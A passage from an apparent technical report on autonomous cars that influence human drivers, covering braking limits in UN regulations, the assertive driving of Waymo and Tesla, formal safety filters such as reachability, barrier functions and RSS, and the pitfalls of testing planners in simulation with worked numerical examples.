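A team can instead forbid the car from making anyone brake harder than a set limit. UN Regulation No. 171 sets such a limit for driver assistance systems, which a person supervises. A system that changes lanes must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind. The calculation assumes the other driver starts braking after 0.4 seconds if the car has had their vehicle in full view for at least a second, and after 1.4 seconds otherwise.

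If the car is doing 25 m/s and a vehicle in the next lane is approaching from behind at 35 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 4 m in the 0.4 seconds before the driver brakes, and by another 16.7 m while the driver slows to 25 m/s. The gap must still be at least 25 m at the end, so the car needs about 46 m behind it when it starts to change lanes, or 56 m with the longer delay. In the slip-road merge, where both cars start at the same speed, it needs 25 m. The designers in that example required only 20 m. The gap wouldn't reach 25 m until 5.5 seconds, half a second before the slip road ends.

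This rule uses positions and speeds to limit the braking that the situation requires. Limiting the braking that the driver model predicts would be a mistake. With a limit of 2 m/s² on predicted braking, the planner couldn't make a cut-in of strength 5 in front of an attentive driver, who would brake at 3 m/s², but could make it in front of a distracted one, who would brake at 1.33 m/s².

A hard limit is easier to test than a courtesy weight, but it puts no penalty on 2.9 m/s² while forbidding 3.1 m/s², so a planner that maximises progress will tend to go right up to the limit. The two methods work better together. The planner can use the limit to rule out the worst plans and the courtesy weight to choose among the rest. The limit may also change. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposal to amend this clause for speeds up to 60 km/h.

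Regulation 171 also normally requires the car to indicate for at least 3 seconds before it starts to change lanes. If the car ends up close in front of somebody, it must not brake harder for the next 2 seconds unless the road, other traffic or an imminent collision makes that necessary. This would restrict a car that merges in front of a person to slow them down. The system must also aim to respect right of way.

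*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the system does the driving on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country it is driving in and forbids it from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A team can foresee that some drivers will be looking at their phones, so it would struggle to defend a merge that is safe only if the other driver is watching.

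Duties can also conflict. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers mustn't cross a double yellow line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic either, and most people would go around the truck. Waymo's cars now go around it too. A team has to decide which duty comes first before it can judge whether the car did the right thing.

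Local custom is another possible standard. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (Landolfi and Dragan, 2018) penalises a car for departing from what nearby drivers do and divides the penalty by how much those drivers vary. The car therefore copies them closely when they agree and ignores them when they don't. In simulation, this let it avoid a stalled car it couldn't detect, but it also made the car speed when everyone else did and follow three cars off at the wrong exit. Custom is a poor limit on influence where drivers routinely cut in close, because a car that copies them will do so too.

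### Assertive driving in deployed cars

Waymo has confirmed that it made its cars more assertive. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*, quotes Ludwick as saying that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco and said that overly passive cars become disruptive. At a four-way stop, one Waymo pulled away alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Another accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its front end. *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), in the trade publication electrive, describes cars that hesitate less and pass obstacles more closely.

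These anecdotes can't show how often the cars make other people brake. Waymo's published crash rates can't either, because they don't include drivers who brake hard and avoid a collision.

Tesla lets drivers choose how assertively its driver assistance system drives. It describes the system's "Mad Max" mode as offering "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the next mode down, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reports that the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla for information about the mode in October 2025 and said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for how the car drives. A driverless car has no such person, so its developer has to build in limits on how it may influence others.

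None of this shows that either company uses a human-influencing planner. Engineers can make a car more assertive without having it predict how people will respond to its plan. They can shorten its wait at a stop sign, let it accept smaller gaps or train it on recordings of confident drivers. Companies rarely publish their planners, and someone watching from the street can't tell the designs apart. We therefore can't use Waymo's safety record, or complaints about its driving, to judge whether Sadigh's kind of planner is safe.

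### The cost of caution and the question of consent

Cars that wait too long or stop in the wrong place also cause problems. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a post about six cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, that stood at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that during a 2025 power cut in the city, driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections.

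The best evidence on crashes comes from Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. Each involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. In one case, a Waymo stopped in a motorway lane just past an entrance ramp. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

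In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Of those 48 Waymos, 24 were waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver should stop, and only six were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. The car on the motorway had stopped because a routing error had taken it onto a road it wasn't qualified to use, and a better model of other drivers wouldn't have fixed that. So the crash reports support improving the car's decisions about where to stop more than they support making it push harder for gaps.

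Sadigh argues that influencing other drivers can make driving safer, and describes her planners' actions as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". A clear early movement can save the driver behind from having to guess what the car will do. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo similarly argues that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable.

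Drivers accept that others will signal and merge, and they have some idea of the rules for both. It is much harder to argue that they have accepted being tested. The car gets the information while the other driver bears the risk, usually without knowing about the test. A fleet also multiplies small risks. If 3,000 cars each tested 20 drivers a day and one test in 100,000 provoked a dangerous reaction, there would be about four such reactions a week. An experiment with eight participants is too small to detect a rate that low.

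A team could start from limits like these and adjust them to local law:

| Kind of influence | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Signalling an intention | Indicate for at least 3 seconds and stay in lane, so that nobody has to react |
| Claiming a gap | Never require more than 3 m/s² of braking, and keep a way out in case the driver doesn't respond |
| Probing a driver | Use only manoeuvres that the car needs for its route anyway |
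| Steering a driver | Give no reward for another driver's speed, lane or route |

The limit on probing would make the car slower to recognise distracted drivers, because it would learn less from gentle cut-ins than from sharp ones. The car would also give way more often to drivers who would have let it in.

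## Adding a safety layer with a formal guarantee

The safety filter enforces limits on braking or distance, because in the planner's reward function, the reward for progress can outweigh a penalty for breaking them. The filter's rules are much simpler than the planner's, so engineers can sometimes prove that the filter will enforce the limits whatever the planner does.

A formal guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds whenever stated assumptions hold. For example, if the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and the car behind responds within a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, a large enough gap rules out a collision. The proof covers every combination of speeds and timings that fits the assumptions, which no amount of test driving can do. But if the car ahead hits a wall, it slows down faster than the proof assumes, so the proof no longer applies.

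### Writing a requirement as a formula

Before proving a property, a team has to state it precisely enough for a computer to check. Sadigh uses signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its main operators are $G_{[a,b]}$ (always between *a* and *b* seconds from now), $F_{[a,b]}$ (at some moment between *a* and *b* seconds from now) and $U_{[a,b]}$ (one condition holds until another becomes true).

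In the slip-road merge, let $g$ be the distance to the driver behind and $y$ the distance the car has moved sideways, both in metres. A team might require

$$G_{[0,6]}(g>20)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,6]}(y>3.5)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The car must stay more than 20 m ahead of the driver behind it for the next 6 seconds, and at some point during that time it must be a full lane's width over.

The robustness score measures how comfortably a drive meets the requirement. It starts from the margin by which each condition holds at each moment. "Always" takes the smallest margin, "at some moment" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. Here is an invented drive:

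| Time | Distance $g$ | Margin over 20 m | Sideways movement $y$ | Margin over 3.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 26 m | 6 m | 0 m | −3.5 m |
| 2 s | 23 m | 3 m | 0.9 m | −2.6 m |
| 4 s | 21 m | 1 m | 2.6 m | −0.9 m |
| 6 s | 22 m | 2 m | 3.8 m | 0.3 m |

The smallest distance margin is 1 m and the largest sideways margin is 0.3 m, so the score is 0.3 m. A positive score means the drive met the requirement. If the driver behind had closed to 18 m at 4 seconds, the score would have been −2 m.

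Distances and speeds in the same formula need to be scaled, because otherwise the score compares metres with metres per second. The score also leaves out anything that happens between samples. Some formulas cover more time than the planner's horizon. For example, "At every moment in the next 10 seconds, the car must come to a stop between 1 and 6 seconds later" can take 16 seconds of driving to check, so a planner with a 5-second horizon can't determine whether it holds.

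Sadigh also computes controls that satisfy a formula for any movement the other car makes within set limits. The program proposes a plan, searches for a movement by the other car that violates the formula, adds that movement to the list the plan must handle, and repeats until the search finds nothing. In a simulated intersection, the formula required the car to stop for 2 seconds whenever both cars were about equally close to the crossing point, to within 2 m. The car stopped after 8 seconds and let the other one pass. The cars in the model are points, so a plan could be correctly proven to satisfy this formula even if it stopped the car half a metre short of the crossing point, where a real car would block the other's lane.

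### When the car isn't sure of the distance

The score above assumes that the car knows $g$ exactly. The thesis also has a probabilistic version, in which a condition has to hold with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. If the car's estimate of the distance has a bell-shaped error with mean $\hat g$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the condition $g>20$ becomes

$$\hat g>20+z\sigma$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of $\varepsilon$ in the tail. With $\sigma$ = 1.5 m, the estimate has to be at least 22.5 m for $\varepsilon$ = 5%, 24.6 m for 0.1%, and 27.1 m for one in a million.

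If the estimate is 21 m, the chance that the true distance exceeds 20 m is about 75%, so the car can't conclude with 95% confidence either that the gap is long enough or that it is too short. Designers have to decide what the car does in that case, and not merging is the obvious default.

The probability applies to each time step separately. A 6-second merge has 30 steps of 0.2 seconds. If the car ran at the 5% limit throughout and the errors were independent, the chance of breaking the requirement at least once would be 79%. Successive readings from one sensor tend to be wrong together, so the real figure would be lower. To keep the total under 5% however the errors are correlated, the limit for each step must be about 0.17%.

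These probabilities are also only as accurate as the model that produces them. In one of Sadigh's simulations, a drone had to stay below a ceiling of unknown height with 95% confidence. Its initial plan went through the ceiling because its first estimate of the height was wrong. Later measurements corrected the estimate.

Computing time depends on which logical operators a formula uses. If it uses only "and" and "always", the time grows with the cube of the number of constraints. "Or", "at some moment" and "until" require yes-or-no variables, which make the problem much harder to solve in the worst case. A choice between merging ahead and merging behind needs an "or", and therefore these variables.

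A more serious safety problem is that the thesis assumes requirements are met beyond the planning horizon. A planner that looks half a second ahead could therefore accept a path that leads to an unavoidable crash 3 seconds later.

### Working out when it is too late

Reachability analysis deals with this by finding the states from which the car can no longer prevent a collision. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 39 m to stop, so it cannot stop before the end of the slip road once less than 39 m remains. In the merge, the car reaches this point after 4.4 seconds.

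With another driver involved, the avoid set contains every state from which that driver could force a collision whatever the car did. Each state $x$ gets a value $V(x)$, such as the smallest separation the car could still ensure if the driver were trying to hit it. The avoid set is where $V$ is zero or less, so the central condition is $V(x)>0$. When $V$ drops below a small buffer, the filter allows only those controls $u_R$ that satisfy

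$$\min_{u_H}\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H)\ge 0$$

Here $f$ is the rate at which the situation changes, and the whole expression is the rate at which $V$ changes under the driver's worst action $u_H$. The filter therefore allows any planner action that keeps $V$ from falling further.

This method allows for other drivers doing anything their cars are physically capable of, but it requires a lot of computation. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) described two cars with seven variables and computed $V$ on a grid of about 10 million points. This took 70 hours on an eight-core processor, although looking up a value while driving is almost instant. Adding another human-driven car with the same grid spacing would require four more variables and, at the same speed per point,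 take about 109 years.

Adding variables can use up the gains from better hardware. Bansal (2020), in *Safe and Data-Efficient Learning for Robotics*, reports a three-variable benchmark that took 2.8 hours with older software and under 2 minutes on two graphics processors. Two more variables with nine values each would multiply the work by 81, using up nearly all of that gain. Bansal also splits large problems into smaller ones, which is much faster but sometimes makes the avoid set larger than necessary.

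### Barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the car correct its course earlier and more gently. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and require

$$\dot h\ge-\gamma h$$

The value of $h$ is allowed to fall quickly when the car is far from the boundary, but only slowly when it is close. At zero, $h$ is not allowed to fall any further, so the car never crosses into the unsafe states.

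For the slip road, let $h$ be the distance left minus the distance needed to stop when braking at 8 m/s², and let $\gamma$ be 1 per second. At 25 m/s, the filter blocks acceleration once $h$ falls to 25 m, which happens after 3.4 seconds. If the car were still going 25 m/s at $h$ = 12.5 m, it would have to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at $h$ = 0, at the full 8 m/s². A reachability filter with no buffer would allow full speed until the last moment and then require braking at 8 m/s² at once.

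When $h$ depends on another car, the condition has to hold for every acceleration that the designers think its driver might choose. The narrower that range, the less the filter intervenes. At each control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, which a car's computer can easily handle.

Finding a suitable $h$ is much harder, because the car must always be able to do what the condition requires. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) tested a related method with a hand-tuned safety function on simulated robot arms. With this method, the arm collided with the simulated person in 19.1% of 1,000 trials, compared with 28.5% without a safety method, and reached its goal in only 52.3%. They blame the hand-tuning, which didn't always account for the limits of the arm's motors.

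### Keeping an escape manoeuvre ready

Another option is to check while driving that the car has a fail-safe manoeuvre available, such as a full stop in lane. At each planning step, a checker adds such a manoeuvre to the end of the first part of the new plan and tests whether the combination avoids everywhere the other vehicles could be. If it does, the car carries out the first part of the plan. Otherwise, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous step, which has already passed the check. As long as the car starts with a checked fail-safe manoeuvre, it will therefore always have one available.

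The positions another driver could reach depend on the braking and acceleration assumed. A driver at 25 m/s who might brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s² could be anywhere on a 5 m stretch of road after one second. That stretch grows to 20 m after two seconds and 45 m after three. Leung and colleagues point out that this kind of check, which they call forward reachability, is practical only over short periods. It makes the car avoid every place the driver might go, ignoring that the car can see where the driver actually goes and react. The check has to run during driving, but it needs to find only one escape, so extra vehicles add far less computation than they do with a reachability table.

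In the merge, the obvious escape is to stop on the slip road. It remains available for 4.4 seconds and doesn't depend on the driver behind. Once the car has crossed into the lane, any escape also depends on that driver leaving enough room.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a set of rules for keeping safe distances. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced it as a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law. Mobileye also designed it to be easy to verify and to avoid the overly defensive driving that confuses people and blocks traffic.

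As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains, a car that is at a safe distance may accelerate or brake as it likes within its limits. If the distance becomes too short, the car has to begin a prescribed "proper response" within its response time. For a car following another in the same direction, the safe distance is

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\text{gentle}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{hard}}}$$

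Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula has the rear car accelerate at $a$ until it responds and then brake at only $b_{\text{gentle}}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\text{hard}}$. (*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) prints the same formula but describes $a$ as the front car's acceleration, which is a slip.)

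Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s when the front car brakes hard, at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1-second response time, then brakes gently, at 4 m/s². It covers 26 m and reaches 27 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 27²/8, or 91 m, to stop. The front car stops in 25²/16, or 39 m. The safe distance is therefore 26 + 91 − 39, or 78 m.

A one-second gap at this speed is 25 m. The formula gives the same 25 m if the rear driver is more cooperative:

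| Assumed behaviour of the rear driver | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² for a second, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 78 m |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² for a second, then brakes at 8 m/s² | 32.5 m |
| Holds speed for a second, then brakes at 8 m/s² | 25 m |

The safety layer needs negligible computation, a few sums for each nearby vehicle. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), the guarantee holds when everyone on the road complies with RSS, but *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect that of all drivers at all times. RSS aims to ensure that a car doesn't cause an accident, which is a weaker property than never being in one. If the car merges at a proper distance and a driver playing a phone game runs into it, that driver is responsible under RSS, but people may still be hurt.

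### Why the guarantee gets in the way of influence

Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are much less than 78 m apart lengthwise. RSS allows this because they are a safe distance apart sideways. A car that merges gives up that sideways distance, so it needs a safe lengthwise distance instead.

The gap in the slip-road merge starts at 35 m. If the autonomous car responds in 0.2 seconds and can always brake at 8 m/s², RSS requires only 6 m to the car in front but still requires 78 m to the driver behind. With 5 m for the car itself, the gap has to be 89 m.

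Limiting the autonomous car to gentle braking doesn't help. If it never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the distance behind it can shrink to 39 m, but it then needs 47 m in front so that gentle braking is enough when the car ahead makes an emergency stop. The total is 91 m.

The required gap shrinks as the driver behind slows down. If they slow at 1 m/s² from the start, as the planner predicts, the gap becomes large enough after about 5.5 seconds. But the car must begin an emergency stop by 4.4 seconds to avoid running out of road, so a filter enforcing both conditions ends the attempt about a second before the gap is large enough. If the driver slows at 1.5 m/s², the gap is large enough just after 4 seconds and the merge can go ahead.

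A safety filter that assumes worst-case behaviour from the human driver still allows the car some influence. The car can indicate, drift within its own lane and wait for the driver to react. The filter blocks any cut-in that is safe only if the driver then yields, which is the manoeuvre a human-influencing planner is best at finding.

The designers could instead let the filter assume that the driver will brake at 1 m/s² or more. The filter then allows the cut-in, and the proof holds for every driver who brakes at least that hard. If one driver in five is too distracted to do so, the guarantee doesn't cover one merge in five, and the car can't be sure beforehand which merges those are. UN Regulation No. 171 takes a middle course and assumes moderate braking by the driver behind. Its 25 m distance for the same merge doesn't account for an emergency stop by the merging car.

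A safety check also helps little if its forecasts are wrong. In Mustafa and colleagues' simulated ramp merges, the planners that collided most often used the same measure of collision risk as the one that never collided, but they underestimated the risk because their forecasts were too optimistic. The planner that predicted before planning consistently overestimated the risk and still collided.

### A full-size car swapping lanes

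Leung and colleagues added a reachability filter to an interactive planner on X1, a full-size test car at Stanford. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance, as cars do where traffic joins and leaves a motorway. The planner predicted how the other driver would respond and updated the car's path about three times a second. A controller followed that path, recalculating 100 times a second, and applied the safety condition whenever $V$ was 0.05 or below.

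The other car was either a virtual car driven with a joystick or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled model. Its human driver sometimes swerved carelessly into X1's path. Speeds averaged about 8 m/s with the virtual car and 4 m/s with the model, compared with 28 m/s in the motorway scenario the test was based on.

Leung and colleagues compared three controllers. The first had no safety condition, so it followed the planner's path and didn't react when the other car swerved. The second switched to the strongest possible avoidance manoeuvre near the boundary, which kept $V$ highest but caused heavy braking and a large swerve out of the lane. The third, the filter's controller, stayed as close to the planned path as the safety condition allowed. It was almost as safe, measured by $V$, as the switching controller and almost as smooth as the first.

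X1 avoided collisions, but the guarantee didn't strictly hold. $V$ dropped below zero with both safety controllers, which the theory rules out. In one run, $V$ fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 in a few tenths of a second. $V$ here measures separation in metres, so −0.3 means that a driver doing everything possible to hit X1 could have made the two cars overlap by 30 cm.

Leung and colleagues trace this mainly to the steering. They built their table on the assumption that the front wheels could turn instantly, but X1 takes about 2 seconds to turn them from one limit to the other. A larger buffer wouldn't fix this. It would have to exceed 0.5, the value when the cars are side by side at 8 m/s, so the filter would block the lane swap even if the other driver were careful. Adding the steering to the model would require an eighth or ninth variable, which may be too much to compute.

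Two design choices weaken the proof further. The controller could break the safety condition for a penalty, so that its calculation always had an answer, which brings back the kind of trade-off a filter is supposed to remove. The table also left out the edge of the road, and some swerves took X1 completely out of its lane. The researchers added a virtual wall as a separate constraint, but the only escape from a state that looks safe in the table might be through that wall.

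The filter was also too cautious about the other driver, because its model let their car change direction instantly. In simulation, a driver could make X1 swerve by keeping slightly towards the line within their own lane. People who learned this could exploit it, much as players of the one-lane bridge game exploited a cautious car.

The experiment is good evidence that a reachability filter can run in real time under an interactive planner and can limit the damage when a prediction fails. It is much weaker evidence that a guarantee would hold at motorway speed, where the steering has less time to respond.

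### Assuming a bit less than the worst

Some recent methods assume that the human driver is neither fully cooperative nor fully hostile. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, apply confidence-aware prediction to the filter, so that it guards against a narrower range of actions the better the model has predicted the driver so far. On recordings of real traffic, this filter was less conservative than traditional methods.

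Pandya and colleagues designed SLIDE specifically to let robots influence people safely. A neural network predicts several ways the person might respond to the robot's plan. The robot plans for the worst of the responses that the network predicts are reasonably likely, so it can use its influence as long as it still has a safe option against any of them. In the tests, a simulated robot arm and a simulated human arm each reached for an object on a table, and the human usually switched to another object when the robot reached for the same kind.

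| Controller | Collisions | Reached a goal | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Assumes the worst physically possible action | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Uses predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

With 1,000 trials per controller, the difference between 14 and 19 collisions could easily be due to chance. The gain in speed is more convincing. SLIDE's collision rate also stayed low, at 1.8%, with a person who never changed their mind, but it rose to 3.8% with one who always went for the object the robot seemed to want. That behaviour was outside the range the network had learned to predict.

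These figures don't prove safety. Even the worst-case controller collided in 14 trials, because a neural network approximates the solution and Pandya and colleagues didn't verify the approximation. They recommend verifying it in future work. Training SLIDE took 61 hours, compared with about 5 for the worst-case controller.

SLIDE's narrower assumption also helped least when the robot was influencing the person. On a scale where 20 covers every possible human action, SLIDE guarded against a range of about 8 on average. Around the times the person changed goals, the range was nearly 13, only about one unit narrower than with predictions that ignored the robot's plan.

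Two other planners limit conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In the earlier cut-in example, a distracted driver left the gap 3.3 m short after two seconds. If one driver in five is distracted, the average shortfall in the worst 10% of cases is 3.3 m. Once the planner estimates a 99% probability that the driver is attentive, this average falls to 0.33 m, and the car can merge with a smaller margin.

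*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) uses this measure to restrict how the car probes other drivers. In *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026), Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu build the same measure into a barrier that tightens when the other driver's type is unclear and relaxes as the car learns more. The planner can therefore predict whether a probe would give it more freedom. Both papers tested their methods in simulated merges and intersections, and the first reports higher success rates and shorter times than existing methods. The margin still depends on the planner's list of driver types.

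A simpler approach is to cap the probability of getting too close. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) sets the cap at 2% over a 5-second horizon, for a car that tries to persuade a driver at an intersection. That is reasonable for a simulation. On the road, a car with 50 such encounters a day could average one violation a day and still be within the cap. A fleet would therefore need a far lower cap and a driver model accurate enough to support it.

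### What lies outside the proof

Even if the assumptions about drivers are perfect, a formal guarantee still depends on assumptions about the physical world. Bansal notes that control-theoretic safety methods typically assume the car's dynamics and surroundings are known. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes the same criticism of RSS, whose equations need correct measurements as well as correct physics.

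The safe following distance shows how much each error matters. If the rear car is travelling at 26 m/s but the sensors report 25, the safe distance is 86 m instead of 78 m. An extra 0.3 seconds of delay before the brakes respond would, on its own, raise it from 78 m to 90 m. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s² while the front car is on dry tarmac, it needs 169 m. The front car can reach dry road while the rear car is still on ice, so two cars that have both followed the rules can end up dangerously close. Keeping a 169 m gap everywhere would avoid that, but few people would want a car that drove that way.

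An undetected object is harder to allow for than a measurement error, because the car can't apply a distance formula to a motorcycle it hasn't detected. The original RSS paper combines different sensing systems to reach a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, and validates them on only about 100,000 hours of recorded data. This calculation multiplies the systems' small failure probabilities, which is valid only if the systems rarely fail together, but heavy spray can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time.

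A team should therefore write down every assumption and its numerical value and, where possible, have the car check it while driving. The car can time its own braking response, estimate grip from small wheel slips and notice when another driver brakes harder than the filter allows for. It can then leave more space or stop attempting merges that depend on influencing other drivers. It can't tell when it has failed to detect a vehicle, such as a motorcycle, so the team has to estimate how often that happens from recordings in which people have labelled every vehicle.

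## Running simulation tests that say something about the road

A formal guarantee covers only drivers who fit its assumptions, so a team needs simulation to test how the planner does with others. But the outcome of a simulated merge depends partly on how the simulated drivers were programmed or trained, so thousands of successful merges may reveal little about real drivers. To get a result that applies to the road, a team should state its claim, choose traffic that can test it, search for failures, and then measure how far it can trust the simulator for that claim.

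### Stating the claim

A testable claim includes the manoeuvre, the conditions, the requirement and the acceptable failure rate. For the slip-road merge, the claim could be that fewer than one merge in 1,000 makes the driver behind brake harder than 3 m/s² on dry slip roads at least 150 m long, with traffic moving at 20 to 30 m/s. A car that never merged would satisfy this, so the team should also claim that the car completes, say, 90% of its attempts.

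If 3,000 randomly chosen merges all stay within the braking limit, they support this claim, but only for the simulated traffic. Suppose the car breaks the limit in one merge in 100 when the driver behind is distracted, and never otherwise. If one simulated driver in 50 is distracted, the failure rate is one in 5,000, well within the claim. If one real driver in five is distracted, the rate on the road is one in 500, twice what the claim allows. More runs would make the simulated rate more precise but bring it no closer to the real one. The team should record the failure rate separately for each type of driver, so that it can recalculate the overall rate when it learns how common each type is on the road.

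### Why log replay cannot test influence

Log replay is an easy way to fill a simulator with realistic traffic, because real people drove every path. The trouble starts when the tested car does something that the recorded car did not. Take the cut-in of strength 5 from earlier sections, and suppose the car needs 4 m of extra gap within two seconds. The gap it gets depends on what controls the driver behind:

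| The driver behind | Extra gap if the car cuts in | Extra gap if it stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay of a driver who held their speed | 0 m | 0 m |
| Log replay of a driver who braked at 2.5 m/s² | 5 m | 5 m |
| The planner's own driver model | 6 m | 0 m |
| A less responsive driver ($b=0.5$) | 2.7 m | 0 m |
| The planner's model, but reacting a second late | 1.5 m | 0 m |
| A driver who speeds up at 1 m/s² to block the car | −2 m | 0 m |

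In log replay, recorded drivers don't react to the planner. A planner that would have worked on the road therefore fails the test if the recorded driver held their speed. If the driver braked for some other reason, the planner passes because of a gap it did nothing to create. A team can detect such a false pass by running every scene twice, with and without the manoeuvre, and counting only the difference in the other driver's behaviour as influence.

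*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) describes a related problem with training. A planner trained among replayed vehicles can learn to wait for a gap that is guaranteed to appear, whereas on a real road it would have to negotiate for one.

Replayed drivers can't react to a manoeuvre. If the autonomous car cuts in too close, the recorded vehicle behind drives straight into it, and the scoring rules have to specify which vehicle is at fault. If the vehicle behind is always at fault, the planner isn't penalised for a dangerous cut-in, but if the fault lies with the car that cut in, even a gentle merge that any real driver would have accommodated counts as a crash.

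Yadav and Meisen nevertheless test their own model with log replay, arguing that with reactive traffic the score would also depend on the accuracy of the traffic model. That is a good reason when the aim is to test how well a car avoids others, but a test of a human-influencing planner also has to measure how other drivers react. A team can address Yadav and Meisen's concern by running the planner against several traffic models and reporting how much the result varies. Log replay is still useful for checking that a software update hasn't broken anything in scenes where the car stays close to its recorded path.

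### How well reactive traffic reacts

In many current benchmarks, the simulated traffic reacts only in limited ways to the car being tested. Yadav and Meisen write that traffic in nuPlan, Waymax and NAVSIM, three benchmarks built on real driving data, mostly replays recordings or follows simple rules. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for traffic models, has a different limitation. The model drives every vehicle, including the autonomous car, and is scored on how closely the result resembles real driving, so it can score well without ever having to react to a car it doesn't control.

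*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests that ability directly. It uses 2,636 scenes from nuPlan and gives the autonomous car a different path from the recorded one. The new path goes in another direction in 799 scenes, is shifted sideways in 900, and follows much the same route at a different speed in 937. A planning model proposed the paths, a set of rules removed those that left the road or required impossible movements, and people checked the rest. In each test, the car follows its new path for 8 seconds, whatever the other vehicles do. The traffic model controls those vehicles and receives the car's movements only as they happen.

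With log replay, the car and at least one other vehicle collided in 83% of the scenes. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary driving, because the researchers chose paths that would conflict with the recorded traffic. They then tested six learned traffic models, counting the vehicles that hit the car and were at fault:

| Traffic | Collisions per scene when the model also drives the car | Collisions per scene when the car follows its own path | Accelerations outside set limits |
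|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | not applicable | 0.983 | 0.2% |
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 | 10.9% |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 | 0.01% |
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 | 0.6% |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 | 9.7% |
| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 | 10.3% |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 | 3.2% |

All six models react to some extent, since they collide less than replayed traffic does. But SMART, CATK and TrajTok, the three that best reproduce recorded driving, have 11 to 15 times as many collisions when the car follows its own path as when the model drives every vehicle. A model can coordinate the vehicles to avoid a collision when it drives them all, but it can't include a car it doesn't control. Resemblance to recordings is a poor guide to which model reacts best. CATK stays slightly closer to the recorded paths than SMART but reacts slightly worse, and MTR has larger position errors than CTG but far fewer collisions.

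The last column shows that about one acceleration in ten by SMART and CATK was outside the limits that the researchers set for a real vehicle. If some of those were emergency braking that no car could manage, the models avoided collisions that would have happened on a road. A team should therefore check the simulated drivers' braking before counting a merge as safe.

How often the traffic model updates its plan matters too. The models in the main comparison updated twice a second, so at 25 m/s a simulated driver can travel 12.5 m before reacting to a cut-in. Zhang and colleagues found that updating more than once a second generally improved the reactions. It didn't help every model, because small errors accumulate with each update.

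The benchmark can't show whether the simulated drivers react as people would. There is no record of how real drivers would have responded to the car's altered path, so the scores instead measure collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and impossible movements. A traffic model in which everybody braked as soon as a car drifted towards their lane could score very well, but it would also make almost any aggressive planner look safe. A team choosing a traffic model to test an influencing planner therefore also has to run the recorded-traffic test for yielding, and reject models that yield more readily than people do.

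### Testing a planner on its own assumptions

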